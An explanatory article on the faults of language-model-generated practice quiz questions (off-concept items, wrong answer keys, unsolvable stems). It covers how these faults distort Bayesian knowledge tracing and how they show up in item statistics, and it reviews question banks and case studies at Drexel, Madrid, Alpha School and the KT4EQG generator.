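# Errors in AI-written quiz questions, and question banks as a remedy

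## What a quiz question must do, and three ways it fails

Practice quizzes are short sets of questions that students answer while they learn a subject, mostly for feedback and not for a grade. Learning software has offered them for decades, and it often uses the answers to estimate what a student knows and pick the next task to match. Teachers and publishers used to write the questions, but many systems now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can write a hundred questions on almost any topic in minutes, but some test the wrong thing, some have a wrong answer marked as right, and some have no answer at all. One remedy developers have tried is to fetch questions from a question bank, a collection of existing questions usually written or checked by people, and let the model write less or nothing.

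### From an answer to the next task

Most of these questions are multiple-choice. The *Guide to Item Analysis* from Penn State's Schreyer Institute gives the usual names for their parts. The stem is the text that poses the problem, and the options are the possible answers. The correct option is the key, and the rest are distractors. Good distractors come from mistakes that students really make, so a wrong choice is informative too. In a learning system, a question also has a label, hidden from students, that names its target concept, the single piece of knowledge or skill the question should test. Researchers on tutoring software often call the target concept a knowledge component.

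A question's label determines which mastery estimate the answer changes. The tutor in *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) keeps a separate estimate for each knowledge component and updates it after each quiz response. When an estimate is low, the tutor gives the student longer explanations, more examples and explicit correction of misconceptions; when it is high, the tutor gives leaner text. Other systems use the estimates to choose problems, and *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (Xia, Schmucker and colleagues, 2025) describes two common rules for doing so. "Mastery hard" serves the most difficult problem available, usually the one with the most unmastered skills; "mastery easy" serves the easiest problem that still contains at least one. Under both rules, the software treats a skill as mastered once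 its estimate passes a threshold, typically 95 per cent.

All of this assumes that the answer depends on the target concept, that the stem leads to exactly one answer, and that this answer is the one marked correct.

### Three failures

Suppose the target concept is adding fractions with different denominators, and a model has to write a question for it.

An AI asked to test adding fractions with different denominators might write "What is 1/7 + 3/7?" and mark 4/7 as correct. The question is clear and the key is right, but the denominators are the same, so the system would credit students with a skill they didn't need to use. This error is called misaligned focus, where students can answer the question but it tests something other than its target concept.

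Or it might write "What is 1/2 + 1/3?", offer 5/6 and 2/5 among the options, and mark 2/5 as correct. This is a wrong key, and a harmful one, because 2/5 is what a student gets by adding the numerators and denominators separately. The term "wrong key" also covers questions where the marked answer is correct but another option is too.

The model might also write an unsolvable question, which has no answer or no single answer, either because information is missing or because its conditions conflict. An example of missing information is, "Maya drinks 1/2 of a bottle of water in the morning and 1/3 of another bottle in the afternoon. How many litres does she drink?" The stem leaves out the size of the bottles. The conditions conflict if a question asks how much pizza is left after Tom eats half of it and Ana eats two thirds of it, because the two amounts add up to more than one pizza.

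The bottle question is unsolvable even though it is on topic, and the sevenths question is off topic even though it can be solved. If the sevenths question had the key 4/14, it would be both off topic and wrongly keyed. Checking for one failure therefore does not rule out another, and researchers who evaluate generated questions tend to score each failure separately. *KT4EQG* (2026), which describes a generator of personalised exercises, uses one measure for alignment with the concept and another for answerability, which is whether the question has enough information for a well-defined solution. *ErrEval* (2026) lists "off topic", "information not mentioned" and "off target answer" as three different errors.

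Wrong keys and unsolvable stems are harder to keep apart, because an unsolvable question has no right answer and any option the model marks will be wrong. *Hallucination-Free Automatic Question & Answer Generation for Intuitive Learning* (Wang and Katsaggelos, 2026) merges the two cases in a formal test that a question fails unless it has exactly one valid answer. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports a Thai exam question that asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but scanning software had misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which left no correct option. This question and the one about Maya's bottles both fail the test. But the noun question has a sound stem and needs only one digit corrected, while the bottle question needs a new sentence. It seems better to count the noun question as a wrong key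 and to keep "unsolvable" for faults in the stem.

Misaligned focus is the easiest failure to overlook, since nothing in the question itself looks wrong. Moore and Diana (2026), in *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items*, stress that fluent wording, agreement with an answer key and measuring the right knowledge are separate properties. In one pilot they review, Firoozi and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, revise 20 economics questions. Experts rated 17 of the revised questions free of writing flaws, but only 14 still tested the intended content after the rewording.

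### What one false mark does to a mastery estimate

The classic way to turn answers into an estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which goes back to Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*. The method assumes that a student either has or has not learned a given skill. The software cannot observe this directly. It sees only right and wrong answers, and it keeps a probability, L, that the student has learned the skill. Two numbers connect the answers to the hidden state. Slip, S, is the chance that a student who knows the skill answers wrongly anyway, and guess, G, is the chance that a student who does not know it answers rightly. Bayes' rule then gives the new probability, in the form that Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out:

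after a right answer: L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: L·S / [L·S + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

The software might start a student at L = 0.5, with a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2, the values that Xia and colleagues give as standard in TutorShop, a platform for tutoring systems. The student works out that 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 and chooses that option. If the key is correct, the estimate rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. If the key is 2/5, the software records the same choice as a mistake, and the estimate falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or about 0.11. A right mark multiplies the odds of mastery by 4.5 and a wrong mark divides them by 8, so the incorrect key makes the estimated odds 36 times too low.

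After each answer, the software also adds (1 − L)T to the estimate, where T is the chance of learning the skill from that round of practice. *pyBKT* (Badrinath, Wang and Pardos, 2021) gives this step for the standard version of the method, which assumes that students do not forget. With TutorShop's value of 0.2 for T, the two estimates become 0.85 and 0.29. If the student answers every further question correctly, and those questions have sound keys, the estimate passes 0.95 on the second question if the first was good, and on the fourth if it was bad.

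Two needless exercises do little harm, but the reverse case looks worse. A student who adds the numerators and adds the denominators will choose 2/5, and the software will confirm the misconception, raise the estimate to 0.82 and perhaps move on after one lucky guess. The other two failures distort the estimate through the same formulas. An answer to the sevenths question is little evidence of whether a student can handle unlike denominators, so the estimate ought to stay near 0.5, but it will still jump to 0.82 or drop to 0.11. The same happens with an unsolvable question, because students can only guess.

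How much a single mark matters depends on the system. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) replayed real practice records through six knowledge tracing methods. On American middle-school mathematics data, with a mastery threshold of 0.80, Bayesian knowledge tracing let 89 per cent of the student-skill histories advance, after 1.4 answers on average. Deep knowledge tracing, which uses a neural network to predict the next response, let 11 per cent advance. The study was not about faulty questions, but when a system decides after one or two answers, a single false mark is at least half of its evidence.

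Software can in principle learn to discount bad questions. Badrinath and colleagues include an extension that fits a separate slip and guess value to each question, so a wrongly keyed question would get a very high slip value. Fitting these values takes many answers to the same question, and a question written on the spot for one student will never get that many.

### Which failures show up in students' answers

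Test designers have long used response data to find faulty questions. A standard tool is the two-parameter model from item response theory:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, and a and b belong to the question. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes the difficulty, b, as the ability at which a student has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises around that point, and so how well the question separates stronger from weaker students. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) reports a median a of 0.65 in a large set of classroom poll questions. At that value, a student one unit above the question's difficulty has a 66 per cent chance of answering correctly, and a student one unit below has a 34 per cent chance. With a = 2, the chances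 would be 88 and 12 per cent. When a is zero, ability makes no difference, and when it is negative, stronger students do worse.

A wrong key tends to make weak students appear to do better than strong ones. Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak students answer 1/2 + 1/3. Among the strong students, 90 choose 5/6 and 5 choose 2/5; among the weak students, 40 choose 5/6 and 45 choose 2/5. With the right key, the success rates are 90 per cent for strong students and 40 per cent for weak ones. With 2/5 as the key, they are 5 and 45 per cent. A simpler index, the correlation between success on one question and the total score, reacts in the same way. The Schreyer Institute recommends a value of at least 0.15 and lists a scoring-key mistake first among the possible causes of a negative value.

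Truong and colleagues give this rule a theoretical basis by proving that if the total score sums up a test taker's ability, every question must correlate positively with that score. Using a related statistic, they picked out the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine tests, and experts confirmed faults in up to 84 per cent of them. The test takers were language models, between 40 and 91 per test, and some of the faults were in the automatic grading, so the figure does not apply directly to classroom quizzes.

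Checking the sign can miss a faulty question or flag a sound one. If a question has a second correct option, able students split between the two, and discrimination may fall without turning negative. Moore and Diana report an association between several correct answers and lower discrimination. Isley and colleagues fit a version of the statistical model in which a can only be positive, so a wrongly keyed question would have a value near zero. A sound question can also have a negative value. In *Identifying Unfair Items in Educational Measurement*, Bakman (2012) examined a university test on which 53 of 55 students got one easy question right. Nothing was wrong with the question, but its correlation with the total was −0.05.

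Misaligned focus may not show up in a question's discrimination, because the formula has no term for what the question was supposed to measure. Nearly all students who can add unlike fractions can also add sevenths, and many who cannot do the first cannot do the second, so the sevenths question will correlate well with the total score. Truong and colleagues show more generally that when a test draws on several skills, two questions that measure different things will still correlate positively if the skills rise and fall together and no question penalises a skill.

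Item 25 in Bakman's exam is a real case that comes close. The lecturer had barely taught its topic, so the question did not match the course, yet its correlation with the total score was 0.32, twice the Schreyer Institute's minimum. Bakman caught it with a different check. He drew a line through the success rates at each total score and found its value at a perfect total. For a fair question the line should reach 100 per cent there, but for Item 25 it reached about 59. This check works when strong students lack the knowledge a question demands, so it would not catch the sevenths question, which every strong student gets right.

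Statistics on students' answers may or may not reveal that a question is unsolvable. If students guess blindly, discrimination will be near zero. But the better students may well assume that Maya's bottles hold a litre each and choose 5/6, and if that is the key, the statistics will look normal.

Response data also arrive only after students have seen the bad question. Checking beforehand can miss faults too. The 2025 California bar exam included weak questions that had passed review, and a language model may do no better as a reviewer. In a dental-education study by Wu and colleagues that Moore and Diana summarise, GPT-4, a model from 2023, found all 7 duplicated questions in a faulty set but only 1 of 23 off-topic flaws and 1 of 6 wrong or missing answers. Newer models may well do better, but the pattern is still informative because a reviewer can find duplicates just by comparing the text,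 while the other two faults require knowing the target concept or solving the problem.

### Searching before writing

Question banks could avoid some of these problems, because someone can check a question once before many students use it. The software still has to find the right question, and most current systems use embeddings to search by meaning.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents a text. A neural network computes the list, and it is trained to give similar texts lists that are close together. "Add 1/2 and 1/3" and "Find the sum of a half and a third" share few words but should have close embeddings. The individual numbers have no readable meaning. What counts as similar depends on the training and may differ from what a teacher considers similar. For example, two word problems about pizza can have close embeddings even though one tests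 fractions and the other tests money.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of closeness. It compares the directions of two lists, u and v, and ignores their lengths. The formula is cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (|u||v|), where u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the lengths. The result runs from −1 to 1. With lists of only two numbers, a request at (2, 1) has a similarity of 1 to a question at (4, 2), which points the same way, 0.8 to one at (1, 2), and 0 to one at (−1, 2). The software ranks the stored texts by this score. The top result may still be a poor match, because it is only the closest text in the collection.

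An index speeds up the search. The software computes the embeddings of all stored texts in advance and arranges them so that it need not compare each request with every one. Some indexes group the texts into clusters and search only the clusters nearest the request, while others link each text to its neighbours and follow the links towards the request. A complete comparison is quick enough for a few thousand questions, but with millions these shortcuts save much time, though they occasionally miss the best match. When someone edits a text, the software must recompute its embedding, or the search will use the old version.

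Retrieval-augmented generation runs such a search before a language model replies. The software splits a collection, for example a textbook, into passages and indexes them. When a request comes in, it finds the closest passages and adds them to the request. The model can then use the course's own facts and definitions and rely less on what it retained from training, though it can still misread the passages.

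A quiz can use retrieval in two ways. In the first, the software retrieves course text and the model writes a new question from it. This should help prevent factual errors and keep the question close to the course, but the model still writes the stem, the options and the key, so every failure described above remains possible. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* (2025) reports a case in which the model had the course materials and still wrote a set of options with no correct answer.

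In the other, the software retrieves a finished question with its stem and key. Any errors in them are then the bank's, and people make such errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well language models reason about statistics, found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam by rechecking every question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. Once someone corrects a wrong key in a bank, it stays corrected. Misaligned focus remains a problem in another form, because the search can return a flawless question on the wrong concept, which is no use to the student. This can happen because of the semantic gap, the mismatch between the words of a request and the words in the questions.

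*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a campus tutor that generates answers to students' open questions but takes its quizzes from banks prepared in advance, which hold 435 questions for six courses. Its developers had first let the model write quiz questions during the chat, but judged the results insufficient for reliable practice. The tutor now grades answers against a stored key in milliseconds. The drawbacks are that the pool of questions is finite, the quiz adapts less to a student's own wording, and someone has to check the bank again whenever the course material changes. The questions had passed automatic checks of their structure and grading, but instructors had yet to review their teaching value.

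## Practice quizzes in courses and schools: what was discarded, flagged and reported

In spring 2025, the instructors of two undergraduate data science courses at Drexel University in Philadelphia wanted five multiple-choice questions for every 10 to 15 minutes of lecture, and they had a language model write them. *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions* reports that they typically had to ask for at least 15 questions to get five good ones. About two thirds of the output did not meet their objectives. ("Retrieval practice" here means recalling something from memory, not searching a collection.)

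The instructors paid for none of the models they tried, which were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash in Google's AI Studio. They noticed no significant difference between the models' questions and mostly used Google's models. In each prompt, they included the relevant part of the lecture notes and asked for one correct answer, three plausible distractors, options with parallel grammar, and no clues in the stem.

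The two-thirds figure is rough, because the instructors describe what usually happened and publish no tally. They introduce it with a remark about their experience since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so older models may have influenced it. Anyone who picks five questions out of 15 also rejects two thirds of them, whatever their quality, although the instructors say the rejected questions fell short.

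### Twelve kinds of fault

The instructors list twelve faults and give an example of each. The table sorts them by the three failures, with "other" for faults that don't affect the concept, the answer key or whether the question can be solved.

| Fault | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the question or options | An array question with no correct option | Wrong key |
| Ambiguous answers | Both "log likelihood" and "cross-entropy" as the cost function of logistic regression | Wrong key |
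| Hallucinations | A question about `arr.rank`, which the lectures never mentioned | Misaligned focus |
| Double concepts | A sentence about overfitting, then a question about underfitting | Misaligned focus |
| Incorrect assumption | "The correct order of steps", when the lecture had only suggested one | Unsolvable |
| Ambiguous question | "The features", which could mean their names or their data | Unsolvable |
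| Hint in the stem | A stem that mentions the section "What is Spark?" and has the answer "Spark" | Other |
| Duplicated options | "The mean of each column" and "the average of each column" | Other |
| Easy distractors | "Sorts the array" as a possible effect of a command called reshape | Other |
| Trivial knowledge | Which property returns an array's shape? (`shape`) | Other |
| Inconsistent formats | A correct option many times longer than the rest | Other |
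| Negations only in distractors | Three options with "do not", "avoid" or "never", and one without | Other |

Some of these questions could go in more than one row. Arrays in NumPy, the Python library used in the courses, have no `rank` attribute. The question offers "True" and "False" among its options, so if the model marked "True", the question also had a wrong key. The underfitting question offers both "reduce regularization" and "add more features", and either can help a model that is too simple for its data. The order-of-steps question could count as a wrong key because two of its options describe workable orders. "Unsolvable" seems a better label because the fault is in the stem, which should have asked for the order suggested in the lecture.

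The six faults under "other" mostly help students who do not know the answer. Even the duplicated options do, in the question about what `np.mean(arr, axis=1)` computes (the mean of each row), because a student who notices that two options mean the same thing can rule out both. The estimate's jump from 0.5 to 0.82 after one right answer assumed that a student without the skill guesses correctly one time in five. If four in five such students can spot the one long option, the estimate should rise only to 0.53.

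The instructors' prompt asked for one correct answer, plausible distractors and no clues, but the model still wrote questions with two correct answers, silly distractors or the answer in the stem. The instructors do not say how often each fault occurred. If most of the rejected questions were merely too easy, the share with a wrong answer key could be far below two thirds.

### A slicing question with no correct option

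The array question is the most serious of the twelve examples. It asks for the result of `arr[-3:, :-1]` on a grid with the rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9. The part before the comma selects rows and the part after it selects columns. A negative number counts from the end, so `-3:` selects everything from the third-to-last row onward, which in this grid is all three rows. The other part, `:-1`, selects every column except the last. The answer is therefore the rows 1 2, 4 5 and 7 8.

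The model offered these options:

- (a) 7 8, then 4 5
- (b) 1 2, then 7 8
- (c) 4 5, then 7 8
- (d) 7 8, then 4 5, then 1 2

All four options correctly drop the last column, so the mistake is only in the rows. Option (c) would be right if the slice started at −2. Option (d) lists all three rows in reverse, as if a negative index meant reading upwards. The stem is sound, so this counts as a wrong key.

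The model made this mistake even though its prompt included the course material. Lecture notes can supply the rule for negative indices, but the model still has to apply it to a new array. Course text should therefore help more with invented attributes than with calculation errors. Running one line of Python would have revealed the error in this question.

### What the students saw, and how they scored

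The instructors checked the questions before class, so students practised only with the selected ones. In week 6 of a ten-week term, lectures in both courses paused after each segment for five questions. Students could try them as often as they liked and learned at once whether they were right. A quiz in week 7 covered the week 6 material. The week 8 lectures had no practice questions, though students could review the notes. A quiz in week 9 covered the week 8 material.

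The average score was 89 per cent on the first quiz (31 responses) and 73 per cent on the second (27 responses). A randomly chosen score from the first quiz is higher than one from the second about 84 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause is harder to establish. The instructors did not assign students to groups at random. Both courses had practice in the same week and none in the same later week, so the two quizzes covered different topics. The second quiz may have been harder, or students may have been busier towards the end of term. The instructors acknowledge that differences in course material could have influenced the result.

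Even if practice caused the whole gap, the comparison would not show that AI-written questions work as well as human-written ones, because no group practised with those. It also does not show how students would have done with all 15 questions instead of the best five. The instructors did not measure how long the checking took, so it is unclear how much time the model saved them.

### A course tool without a filter

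A tool at the Technical University of Madrid sent its questions straight to students. *Using AI-powered multiple-choice question generation for self-regulated learning* (Barra, Pilicita and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in four computing courses on databases and web technologies in 2023/24 and 2024/25. Students chose a topic and a difficulty, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote questions on the spot. The model received the student's earlier answers but no course material. Using the tool was voluntary and did not affect grades.

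Of 593 enrolled students, 325 used the tool, generating 38,752 questions. Each question had a button for reporting it as incorrect, and students reported 327 questions, or about 0.85 per cent. Five professors reviewed the reports and found that 98 of these questions were correct. The other 229, or 0.59 per cent of all the questions the model wrote, had faults.

The professors found problems with the wording or the options in 168 of the 229 questions. In 81 the marked answer or its explanation was wrong, and 9 were outside the course. These counts overlap because some questions had several faults. The professors counted questions with no correct option, or with several, as problems of wording or options, so the 81 do not include every question whose marked answer was wrong or was not the only correct one. One such question asks which of atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability is not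 one of the ACID properties of databases. ACID stands for those four words, so no option is correct, but the model marked durability. Another asks how to compare two values in JavaScript and marks `==`, although `===` is also right.

In some questions, the model's explanation contradicted the answer it had marked as correct. For a question about which HTML attribute creates a link to an email address, it marked "mail", but the explanation gave "href", which was also an option. In other questions, the explanation supported the wrong answer. For a question about listing all databases in MongoDB, the model marked "show databases()" as correct instead of the right option, "show dbs".

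Barra and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that explanations were often right when the key was wrong, since a student who reads the explanation can notice the mistake. By their percentages, about half of the 81 questions had a sound explanation. But students probably find it easier to report a question that contradicts itself than one that is consistently wrong, so sound explanations could well be less common among all questions with wrong keys.

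The count of nine out-of-scope questions is also a poor measure of how common misaligned focus was, although Barra and colleagues read the low number as a sign that the tool fits the courses well. Students can notice when a question covers something they weren't taught, as one did in the web course by asking about the React method `componentDidUpdate`, but they are much less likely to report a correct question that tests a neighbouring concept, especially when the button is labelled "Report incorrect question".

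### Why two thirds and 0.85 per cent do not conflict

At Drexel, the instructors reviewed every question before use and rejected any with a fault, including being too easy. In Madrid, students saw the questions while practising and reported only those that seemed incorrect. The Madrid professors counted options that posed no challenge as a fault, but they reviewed only the questions students had reported.

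The Madrid count includes a faulty question only if a student noticed the fault, trusted their own judgement over the software, and reported it. This is especially difficult when the answer key is wrong, because a student who picks the correct option is told it is wrong and may believe it, while a student who picks the option wrongly marked as correct has no reason to complain. The database students answered 79 per cent of their questions correctly and reported 1.19 per cent. The web students answered 67 per cent correctly and reported 0.69 per cent. This would make sense if reporting depends on knowledge, though the courses also differed in topic and difficulty.

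Simple arithmetic shows how much room this leaves. The share of questions that students report and professors confirm is the true share of faulty questions multiplied by the chance that a student reports a faulty one:

confirmed share = faulty share × chance of a report

The share of questions confirmed as faulty is 0.59 per cent. If students reported one faulty question in ten, 5.9 per cent of all questions were faulty. If they reported one in fifty, about 30 per cent were. For two thirds to be faulty, students would have had to report fewer than one in a hundred. That rate seems too low for wrong answer keys but is easy to imagine for questions that were merely too easy.

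Nobody knows the actual error rate, because the professors did not check a sample of unreported questions. Barra and colleagues say that 0.85 per cent reflects what users perceived and is not a verified error rate, and they recommend checking such a sample in future studies. They also write that the real rate "may be slightly higher", but nothing in their data supports the word "slightly". The survey is weak evidence that the difference is larger. Among the 47 students who answered it, the average response on detecting errors was 2.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is close to neutral. Students who had almost never seen an error would probably have answered lower.

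The two studies also used different models, prompts and subjects, so their rates could have differed even with identical checks. An instructor can use a rejection rate to decide how many questions to request, and a developer can use a flag rate to estimate how many complaints to expect. A system that updates a mastery estimate would need the probability that the next question has a wrong answer key, which neither rate provides.

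Some older studies counted wrong answers directly. *Large language models for generating medical examinations*, a systematic review of studies from before 2025, lists wrong or alternative answers in 6.6 per cent of the questions in a study by Klang and colleagues and 13 per cent of those in one by Ayub and colleagues. In computing, Tran and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 produced correct answers for 78.5 per cent of questions, compared with 31 to 37 per cent for GPT-3.

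### Alpha School

Alpha School is an American network of private schools in which software does most of the academic teaching. Students use it for about two hours each morning, and tuition can reach $75,000 a year. Arshad (2026) reports in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* that the adults in the classroom are "guides" who do not plan lessons or grade homework. They therefore do not have the role of the Drexel instructors, who threw out ten questions to keep five, so any checking has to happen before the questions reach the classroom.

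Hecker (2025), in *on joe liemandt on alpha school*, quotes Alpha School's principal, Joe Liemandt, as saying that its AI generates personalised lesson plans and lessons. The school does not use AI mainly as a chatbot. As Hecker understands it, a component called Incept uses a language model to write sets of questions and answers as variations on templates. A template can help keep a question on its concept, but each variation with new numbers or wording may need a new answer key.

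In early 2026, the technology news site 404 Media reported that Alpha's AI-generated teaching material was often poor. Its investigation, *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, draws on leaked internal documents and accounts from former employees. It reports that the AI generated faulty lesson plans, which by the company's own account sometimes did "more harm than good", and that Alpha copied material from other online courses without permission to train its AI. Walker (2026), in *AI School Praised by McMahon Reportedly Does "More Harm Than Good"*, quotes an internal assessment that calls the accuracy of the AI's content "a concern".

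WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) is a radio interview with the 404 Media reporter Emanuel Maiberg, who found, according to its summary, that the lessons gave students "illogical multiple-choice questions". This could mean that the questions had unsolvable stems, no correct option, or distractors that made no sense. Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, a short summary of the same investigation, adds that staff had raised concerns about accuracy and that the school is accused of using AI to judge whether AI-made materials were suitable.

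An Alpha spokesperson said in a statement to WBUR that the company "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology platform, student privacy practices and AI learning tools. The statement does not mention the multiple-choice questions. In Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids*, from August 2026, spokesperson Anna Davlantes says that the company's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly" to find improvements.

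The leaked documents are stronger evidence than a parent's complaint would be, because they suggest that people inside the company had seen the faults. But neither 404 Media nor Alpha has published an error rate, so we can't tell whether one question in ten was faulty or one in a thousand. It is also unclear which models wrote the faulty questions and how many of those questions reached students. The software may have improved since the documents were written.

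Alpha does release scores on a standardised test of mathematics and reading, but they do not fill this gap. Scientific American notes that the company has not released the data behind its claims. Andrew McEachin, a researcher who helped develop the test, says that strong scores may reflect who attends the school. Arshad describes internal data showing that only 42 per cent of students met the goal of learning twice as fast in both subjects. Bad questions could contribute to such a shortfall, but so could an unrealistic goal. The software has spread to public schools in Texas and South Carolina, where Arshad reports over 2,600 users.

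## KT4EQG: questions that miss the concept they were asked to test

The Drexel and Madrid counts don't show how often a question tests the wrong concept, because nobody compared each question with a stated target. *KT4EQG*, published in May 2026 by a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara and four other institutions, makes that comparison. Its software picks one concept for a student, a language model writes a question on it, and a separate program scores how well the question matches the concept.

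### Picking a concept for the student

The software uses KT² to pick the concept for each question. *A Hierarchical Probabilistic Framework for Incremental Knowledge Tracing in Classroom Settings* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, which is designed for classes with little data. KT² arranges concepts in a tree, with broad ones above the narrower ones they cover. It assumes that a student who has mastered a broad concept has mastered everything under it, so a right answer on one concept also raises the estimated mastery of related concepts.

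Suppose "sequences" covers two narrower concepts, finding a later term and adding up the terms. A student has a 30 per cent chance of having mastered sequences and, if not, a 40 per cent chance of knowing each part. The initial estimate of the chance that the student knows each part is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If students who know a part answer correctly 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent, one right answer on finding a later term raises the estimate for that part to 0.85. It also raises the estimate for "sequences" from 0.30 to 0.44 and for adding up the terms from 0.58 to 0.66, although the student never practised adding up terms.

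For each candidate concept, the software calculates how a right answer would change every estimate in the tree, adds up the new estimates and picks the concept with the highest total. It always assumes a right answer because students can review a solution and try again. In a test with 66 concepts, weaker students tended to get concepts they had already largely mastered, while stronger students got harder ones.

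The calculation also assumes that the question tests only the chosen concept. If it doesn't, the false evidence affects more than one estimate. In the example, a right answer to an irrelevant question would raise three estimates.

### Training the question writer

The question writer is Qwen3-8B, a small open model that Alibaba released in 2025. The researchers first trained it on existing exercises with concept labels, so that it learned to write an exercise for a given label. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote four questions per prompt, the scoring program graded them, and training made the model more likely to write questions like the higher-scoring ones.

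The scoring program, or alignment verifier, is an embedding model. The researchers trained it to place each question close to its own concept and far from others, including concepts under the same parent, which are the easiest to confuse. The reward is

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − m) / (τs)))

Here g is the verifier's score for the question and its target concept, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the verifier's scores for that question across all concepts, and τ controls how steeply the reward rises. With the paper's listed τ of 0.07, the reward is 0.5 when the target's score is average and 0.95 when it is only a fifth of a standard deviation above average. In the second case, if the scores for 66 concepts followed a bell curve, about 28 concepts would score higher than the target.

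The average reward rose from 0.78 for the untrained model to 0.88 after the labelled exercises and 0.94 after reinforcement learning. This is clear progress by the verifier's measure, but a reward of 0.94 does not mean that 94 per cent of the questions test their concept. The reward also does not account for whether a question can be solved. The model writes no answers, so the study provides no evidence about wrong answer keys, and a quiz system would need to get its answers from another source.

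### Results with simulated students

No student answered the generated questions. The researchers took real practice records from two datasets, XES3G5M (third-grade mathematics exercises) and MOOCRadar (online courses). They used three modules from each dataset and up to 300 students per module, and cut each record off after 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 exercises. They then simulated several rounds of practice. In each round, a model wrote a question, the verifier labelled it with the concept it practised, and KT² updated the student's estimates as if the practice had succeeded. The final "exam score" is KT²'s predicted success rate on a fixed set of questions.

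The baselines were two mathematics problem generators, ScaleQuest and PromptCoT-2.0, and Qwen3-8B without the extra training. Each ran once with a concept it selected itself and once with the concept KT² selected. The table gives percentage exam scores for the mathematics modules.

| Method | Application | Computation | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 62.9 | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, own choice of concept | 66.7 | 70.4 | 74.2 |
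| Qwen3-8B, given the concept | 73.8 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| ScaleQuest, given the concept | 76.4 | 74.5 | 79.3 |
| PromptCoT-2.0, given the concept | 78.3 | 75.9 | 78.9 |
| KT4EQG | 80.4 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| Random concept, perfect match | 78.6 | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| Best concept, perfect match | 82.7 | 82.2 | 81.6 |

In the last two rows, the software credits the student with practice on a concept without asking a question, so these rows show what a generator would achieve if its questions always tested the intended concept. On the application module, KT4EQG gets 88 per cent of the possible gain, and Qwen3-8B gets 55 per cent even when it receives the best concept. The rest is lost to questions that, according to the verifier, practised something else.

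In four of the six modules, practising a random concept with questions that always tested it (the random row) beat every baseline, including those that received the best concept. So, at least in this simulation, a generator that misses its target can remove all the benefit of choosing a good concept.

KT4EQG had the highest score of any generator in all six modules, but the comparison favours it. The verifier that decided which concept a question practised had also supplied KT4EQG's training reward, and KT² both chose the concepts and predicted the exam results. When two other knowledge-tracing methods replaced KT² for the final prediction, KT4EQG came first in 6 of 12 comparisons. Under one of those methods, plain Qwen3-8B with the given concept scored 81 per cent on the application module and KT4EQG scored 76. The MOOCRadar modules are also an easy test of alignment because they have only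 three, four and eight concepts to choose from.

### An arithmetic sequence with two different steps

The KT4EQG paper includes sample questions for four concepts, one of which is "Arithmetic Sequence Application". An arithmetic sequence rises or falls by the same amount each time, like 5, 7, 9, 11.

Given this concept, Qwen3-8B wrote a problem about two numbers in the ratio 3:4 that differ by 5. It asks for the remainder when the smaller number is divided by the larger. The numbers are 15 and 20, and 20 goes into 15 zero times, so the remainder is 15. The problem has a definite answer, but a student can find it without knowing anything about sequences.

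KT4EQG's own question looks much better. It gives 13 as the 5th number in a sequence and 21 as the 9th, adds that "each number is 4 more than the previous one", and asks for the 15th. But there are four steps from the 5th number to the 9th, and the numbers rise by 8, so each step must be 2. With steps of 4, the 9th number would be 13 + 4 × 4 = 29. The answer depends on which condition the student ignores:

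- From the two given numbers, with a step of 2: 13 + 10 × 2 = 33
- From the 5th number, with a step of 4: 13 + 10 × 4 = 53
- From the 9th number, with a step of 4: 21 + 6 × 4 = 45

The question is unsolvable, though changing the 4 to a 2 would repair it. Perhaps the model confused the step with the number of steps, which is 4. The researchers still give the question a tick, which means that it tests the concept's core reasoning. That is defensible, because a student does have to count steps and multiply. But a question can have a high alignment score and still be unfit for students, since one who does both correctly and answers 53 would be marked wrong if the key is 33.

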